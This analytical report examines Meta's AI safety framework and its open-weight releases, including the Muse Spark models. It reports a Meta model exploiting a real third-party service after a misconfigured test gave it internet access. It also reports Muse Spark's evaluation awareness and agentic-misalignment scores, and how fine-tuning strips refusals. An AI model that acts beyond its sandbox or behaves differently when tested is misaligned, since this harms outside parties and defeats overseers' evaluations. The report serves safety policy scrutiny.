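Very little of SaferAI's rating addresses open-weight release. Two criteria come closest. The first is whether a company's tests match the effort a real attacker would make, for example by fine-tuning the model in case attackers obtain the weights. The second is how the company allows for improvements after training. Meta scored 50% on the first and 25% on the second. Under the paper's weighting, the two together make up 2.25% of the total score (25% × 50% × 40% × 45%). Criteria for protecting a model from theft and unauthorised access make up about 6%, but these matter before an open release and hardly at all for the same model afterwards.

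Some of Meta's high scores also matter less for a model that anyone can download. Meta scored well for planning to watch for new risks after deployment and add them to its threat models, but with open weights it could apply what it learned only to later releases. Stelling and colleagues also found that the framework's first version promised to stress-test safeguards only for models that Meta was not considering for external release. The second version requires Meta to validate its mitigations before releasing a high-risk model.

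The 2026 index has one directly relevant indicator, "Protecting Safeguards from Fine-tuning", which measures whether a developer stops people from disabling a model's safety mechanisms by training it further. The institute files it under current harms, so it doesn't affect Meta's C- for its framework. Meta's D- for current harms also reveals little about how it did on this indicator, because the experts give one grade for all nine indicators in that domain. Their published comments on Meta in that domain concern children's safety and sexualised companion chatbots. They also finished gathering evidence before Meta released Muse Glimmer in August and Muse Spark Open in October.

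An older scorecard addressed open release more directly. Before Meta had a framework, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence gave Meta's safety policies 48%, taking off marks mainly for weaknesses in securing model weights and in preventing and monitoring misuse. The Centre acknowledged that this touched on the dispute over open release. But Meta's supporters could reasonably reject the score, because a rater who requires secure weights has more or less decided that dispute in advance.

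SaferAI's governance scores are probably its most useful for judging open releases, even though it did not design them for that. Nobody can recall open weights, so it matters more that someone independent can challenge the decision before release. Meta scored zero for internal audit and 10% for external audit, and in July 2026 the Future of Life Institute still recommended that Meta set up a way to audit the framework. The framework's second version names the people who decide, but one of them, the Chief AI Officer, also leads model development.

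## What Meta tested before each release, and whether it kept to its framework

Other people will change any model that Meta releases openly. The second version of the framework requires Meta to account for this, so the decision to release a model depends on whether tests beforehand can show what those changes might produce.

### What tests before release can show

A developer can retrain its own model to be as dangerous as possible and measure the result. OpenAI did this before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss model card*, its Safety Advisory Group concluded that even when retrained with OpenAI's own tools, the model did not reach "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI report training one version on tasks related to creating biological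 threats, with web browsing, and another on hacking puzzles. Both did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was itself below High. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model, which had not been retrained, came close to the retrained version.

This is good evidence that gpt-oss-120b had little dangerous capability to unlock, but it doesn't show that the model's refusals would hold, because OpenAI assumed they wouldn't. The result may also become outdated, because attackers keep the weights while training data and tools improve.

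Developers can also keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering its training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after removing text that could help with biological weapons. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of such text, more than ten times better than safeguards added after training. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. But the models could still use dangerous information given to them, for example through a search tool.

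So filtering delays attackers and makes them use more resources. It is unclear how well the result applies to a model more than a hundred times larger, which might infer some of the missing material from ordinary biology.

A developer can therefore make a decent case for openly releasing a model that stays below the danger level after a serious attempt to retrain it. That case is much harder to make for a model that is above the level before anyone attacks it.

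### Llama 4 and Code World Model

Meta released Llama 4 with open weights in April 2025, two months after the framework's first version. Meta had committed to following the framework's processes for frontier models, but it had not promised to tell the public which models counted as frontier or how it rated them. The first version also did not require tests against attackers who retrain a model. Outsiders therefore had few specific promises to check the release against.

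Meta published more about Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter open model for programming that it released in September 2025. In its preparedness report, Meta concluded that the model posed no frontier risks beyond those already present in the AI ecosystem. It based this conclusion on comparisons with other open models and did not test the effects of malicious fine-tuning.

The comparison partly excuses the omission, because if equally capable open models exist, an attacker can retrain one of those instead. But this reasoning assumes that Meta's model and the others gain about as much from hostile retraining, which Meta did not test. OpenAI had published a retraining study a month earlier, so Meta had an example to follow, though the first version of the framework did not require it to.

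### Muse Spark: rated high and kept closed

Muse Spark, which Meta launched in April 2026, was the first big test of the framework's second version. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* rated the model high for chemical and biological risk before mitigations, because Meta could not rule out that an unprotected public release would materially help an attacker. It rated cybersecurity and loss of control moderate or lower. After mitigations, it rated all three risks moderate or lower, and Meta put the model into its assistant, Meta AI, without publishing the weights.

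Meta lists three kinds of mitigation for the chemical and biological risk: refusing dangerous questions, detecting and deterring people who keep trying, and monitoring possible attackers' behaviour over time. The last two work only while people use the model through a supervised service. Muse Spark refused or answered safely 98% of the time on BioTIER, the benchmark for which the framework gives an illustrative pass mark of 80%, but Meta measured this on the whole deployed system, including its filters.

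Meta also credits filtering of the pretraining data, the kind of safeguard most likely to outlast retraining, but the filtering left in a lot of relevant biology. Muse Spark scored 88.4% on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological weapons, against 88.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The test is only a rough proxy for danger, but Meta's own high rating is consistent with the result.

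Meta's framework gives 50% as an illustrative maximum on a loss-of-control test of agentic misalignment, meaning harmful behaviour when a model acts with some independence. Muse Spark scored 47.7%, which is within that maximum but far worse than GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which both scored 0%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly worse than Muse Spark, at 51.4%.

Apollo Research, an outside tester, found that Muse Spark showed more awareness of being in an evaluation than any model it had seen. Meta's follow-up found that this awareness affected the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which concerned dangerous capabilities or the launch decision. Meta concedes that a sufficiently strategic model could make the whole evaluation look credible, and that behavioural tests alone cannot rule this out.

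Meta found the risk acceptable for deployment within Meta AI. Its *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026) records that the company kept to that setting when it released a further version in June. This is how the second version of the framework is supposed to work. Meta found a high risk, added safeguards suited to a closed product, and did not claim that they would also work for a downloadable model.

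### Muse Spark 1.1 and the cybersecurity rating

In July 2026 Meta opened the next model, Muse Spark 1.1, to outside developers through an API, which lets their software use the model on Meta's servers. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) keeps the high chemical and biological rating and says the company could no longer rule out a high rating in cybersecurity. The new model solved 92.9% of the hacking puzzles in the Cybench benchmark on the first attempt, up from 65.4%. Meta again judged the risk after mitigations to be moderate or lower.

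In *Assessing Muse Spark 1.1 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the security firm Irregular found clear but limited progress. The model completed one simulated attack from start to finish, whereas its predecessor had completed none. It often gained a foothold but then lost track of the plan. Skilled criminals who can supply the plan may still get a lot of help from such a model, so this limitation is less reassuring about their attacks than about fully automated ones.

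Meta's July refusal results are more informative about open weights than its April ones, because the headline scores are for the model without outside filters. Without those filters, Muse Spark 1.1 refused or answered safely on 97.7% of BioTIER questions. The success rate of attacks on the StrongREJECT benchmark fell from 25.2% for the first Muse Spark to 0.5% for Muse Spark 1.1. But those attacks work through prompts, and someone who has the weights can change the model instead.

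Meta also tested what the model could do without refusals, using a "helpful-only" version that had never undergone refusal training. This covers part of what a malicious fine-tuner could achieve, but not the new skills a model could gain from further training in biology or hacking. The second version of the framework requires Meta to try such training only when it might release the weights or let customers fine-tune the model, so leaving it out of the main test set-up was not a breach.

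A cybersecurity evaluation that Meta ran with Irregular also went wrong, in an incident that AI Incident Database's *Muse Spark 1.1* dates to 5 August 2026. A misconfigured test environment reportedly gave a Meta model internet access, and the model exploited a flaw in a real third-party service. Meta promises to update a preparedness report after a "major incident", but the framework's glossary does not define the term.

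### Muse Glimmer and the edge of the definition

Five days later Meta released Muse Glimmer, its 30-billion-parameter open model. ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026) reported the launch together with Zuckerberg's essay on openness. Meta said the model fell outside its definition of frontier AI, so the framework did not require a preparedness report. Meta still assessed the three risk areas, and the model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B*, gives the chemical and biological risk as moderate or lower.

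The exclusion is plausible for a model of Glimmer's size. It would not apply if Glimmer were as advanced as the first Muse Spark, because the framework also covers any model that matches one Meta has already found dangerous without mitigations. However, Meta first decides whether a model is frontier, and the framework requires retraining tests only for models that are. A small open model that becomes dangerous after retraining could therefore miss the test designed to discover the danger.

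### Muse Spark Open

On 15 October 2026 Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open, a model with 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active at a time. *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* (Chen, 2026) treats the release as a change of direction, and it was a much bigger step than Glimmer. The release is the best available test of whether the framework's second version can govern an open release.

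Meta's PyTorch team confirms in *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) that Muse Spark Open is Muse Spark 1.2, which Meta launched in August, with extra safety training. The team adds that the model shares its base with Muse Spark 1.3. When Constantin reported on Muse Spark 1.3 in September, Meta would not commit to publishing its weights.

#### Applying the rule

If a model's risk is high before mitigations, Meta must reduce it to moderate with safeguards that hold up in the setting where people will use the model.

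Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) does not give the model's rating before mitigations. That rating was probably high, at least for chemical and biological risk. Meta had rated both Muse Spark and Muse Spark 1.1 high, and Muse Spark 1.2 was a later model in the same family. The framework presumes that a model with minor modifications inherits the rating of the model it is based on, so extra safety training would not by itself change the rating.

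The next step is to ask which mitigations are left once the weights are public.

| Mitigation | On Meta's servers | After download | After malicious fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters on questions and answers | Meta runs them | Users can leave them out | Users can leave them out |
| Misuse detection and long-term monitoring | Meta can watch and block users | Meta cannot see private use | Meta cannot see private use |
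| Training to refuse | Works, with some failures | Works, with some failures | Enough retraining removes it |
| Filtering of training data | Limits what the model knows | Limits what the model knows | Slows an attacker, who can supply the missing knowledge |

PyTorch says the extra safety training is meant to make the model "more robust against misuse as a standalone model without system guardrails". This is a sensible response to the loss of Meta's filters, and it may well stop a casual user who downloads the model and asks it something dangerous. It does not address the harder part of the rule, which concerns an adversary who can train the model further.

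In the announcement, Meta writes that its results show "strong safeguards across risk categories measured" and that the model met the thresholds its framework requires for release. It refers readers to the model card for detailed results and says a full evaluation report will be "available soon". The announcement itself contains no ratings, before or after mitigations, and no evidence that the safeguards still work after retraining.

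Meta could not reasonably treat hostile retraining as too obscure to test. It encourages developers to customise the model, and on the day of release its PyTorch team announced that a training tool called TorchTitan already supported supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on it. There is nothing improper about this, since customisation is much of the point of open weights.

#### How Meta could have reached a moderate rating

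Meta might have a good answer, because the framework lets it consider an attacker's costs and other obstacles, such as access to computing power, restricted materials or a laboratory. Retraining a model of this size is expensive, and making a weapon takes more than knowing how. But Meta advertises that two Apple desktop computers can run the model. This weakens any argument that only a well-funded organisation could use the model at all, although large-scale retraining would still be expensive.

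Meta might also argue that releasing Muse Spark Open added little to what attackers could already download. In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, Lambert (2026) calls it the strongest American open model "by quite some margin" but places it behind Chinese models released months earlier. If that ranking is right, withholding the model would have denied attackers less than its size suggests.

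This is probably the best argument for the release, but it needs a more specific comparison than Lambert's, which covers general performance. A model can trail on a general index and still be better at biology. OpenAI compared its retrained model with other open models on the dangerous tasks, and Meta could do the same. Meta would also need to account for the base model that Muse Spark Open shares with Muse Spark 1.3. If much of the difference between the two models comes from later training, a capable group could try to close some of the gap with its own training.

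OpenAI also had an easier case to make. It argued that gpt-oss-120b stayed below High even after hostile retraining. Meta can't use that argument if Muse Spark Open was already high before mitigations. It would have to show either that the remaining safeguards hold, which would be a remarkable technical result, or that other obstacles keep an attacker from succeeding.

Meta still withholds some models. Kitson (2026) reports in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Meta wants to keep the more advanced Muse Wonder proprietary, with Alexandr Wang citing security and performance. Because he gave both reasons, it is hard to tell how much safety influenced this decision, since a company would also want to keep its best-performing model proprietary for commercial reasons.

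### Did Meta keep to its framework?

Meta says it evaluated the October release, Muse Spark Open, under the "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework", but the April document has a different name. If the framework Meta names is a replacement with different rules, Meta could have complied with it while falling short of the April version. The judgements below use the April text.

#### Possible breaches

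Meta did not clearly breach its framework in any of these releases. The closest case is the timing of the Muse Spark Open report. In the framework's second version, Meta promises to publish a preparedness report "in a timely manner in connection with the deployment", and to update an existing report promptly when a closed model becomes open. Meta had not yet published the full evaluation report on release day.

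Meta can reply that it supplied detailed results in the model card and that "timely" does not mean "simultaneous", which is a fair reading of the wording. Meta would breach its framework if it released the weights without retraining the model to find its upper limit, or without validating the mitigations for a high-rated model, but details missing from an announcement do not prove that it skipped either step.

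#### Gaps in the text

The loose deadline matters more for an open model than for a closed one, because Meta cannot withdraw the weights if outsiders find a serious mistake in a late report. Requiring Meta to publish the full report before it releases the weights would delay the release by a few weeks at most, and would let critics point out mistakes while Meta could still act on them.

Meta also does not explain how the framework's security requirements for high-rated models fit with its rules on release. The framework requires tighter access controls to prevent anyone from stealing or tampering with these models' weights, yet it allows Meta to publish the weights once mitigations have reduced the risk. This is coherent only if the mitigations still work once the weights reach the people the access controls were meant to keep out.

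Code World Model came under the first version of the framework, which did not require testing with malicious fine-tuning. Muse Glimmer came under the second, which requires it only for models that count as frontier. Meta followed the framework in both cases, as far as its public statements show, and did some testing of Muse Glimmer that the framework did not require.

#### What outsiders cannot check

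Even with a complete report, outsiders would have to rely on Meta for some of the most important facts. They cannot easily tell how hard Meta tried to make a model dangerous, and a weak attempt would make the model look safe. Outsiders can now repeat some of this work on Muse Spark Open, but they lack Meta's unpublished tests of dangerous skills.

Zuckerberg promised in August that independent directors would review whether each open release met the safety criteria. The October announcement doesn't mention these directors either, though they may have done the review. Meta could settle whether they did by publishing the date of the review and the evidence they saw, without revealing anything useful to an attacker.
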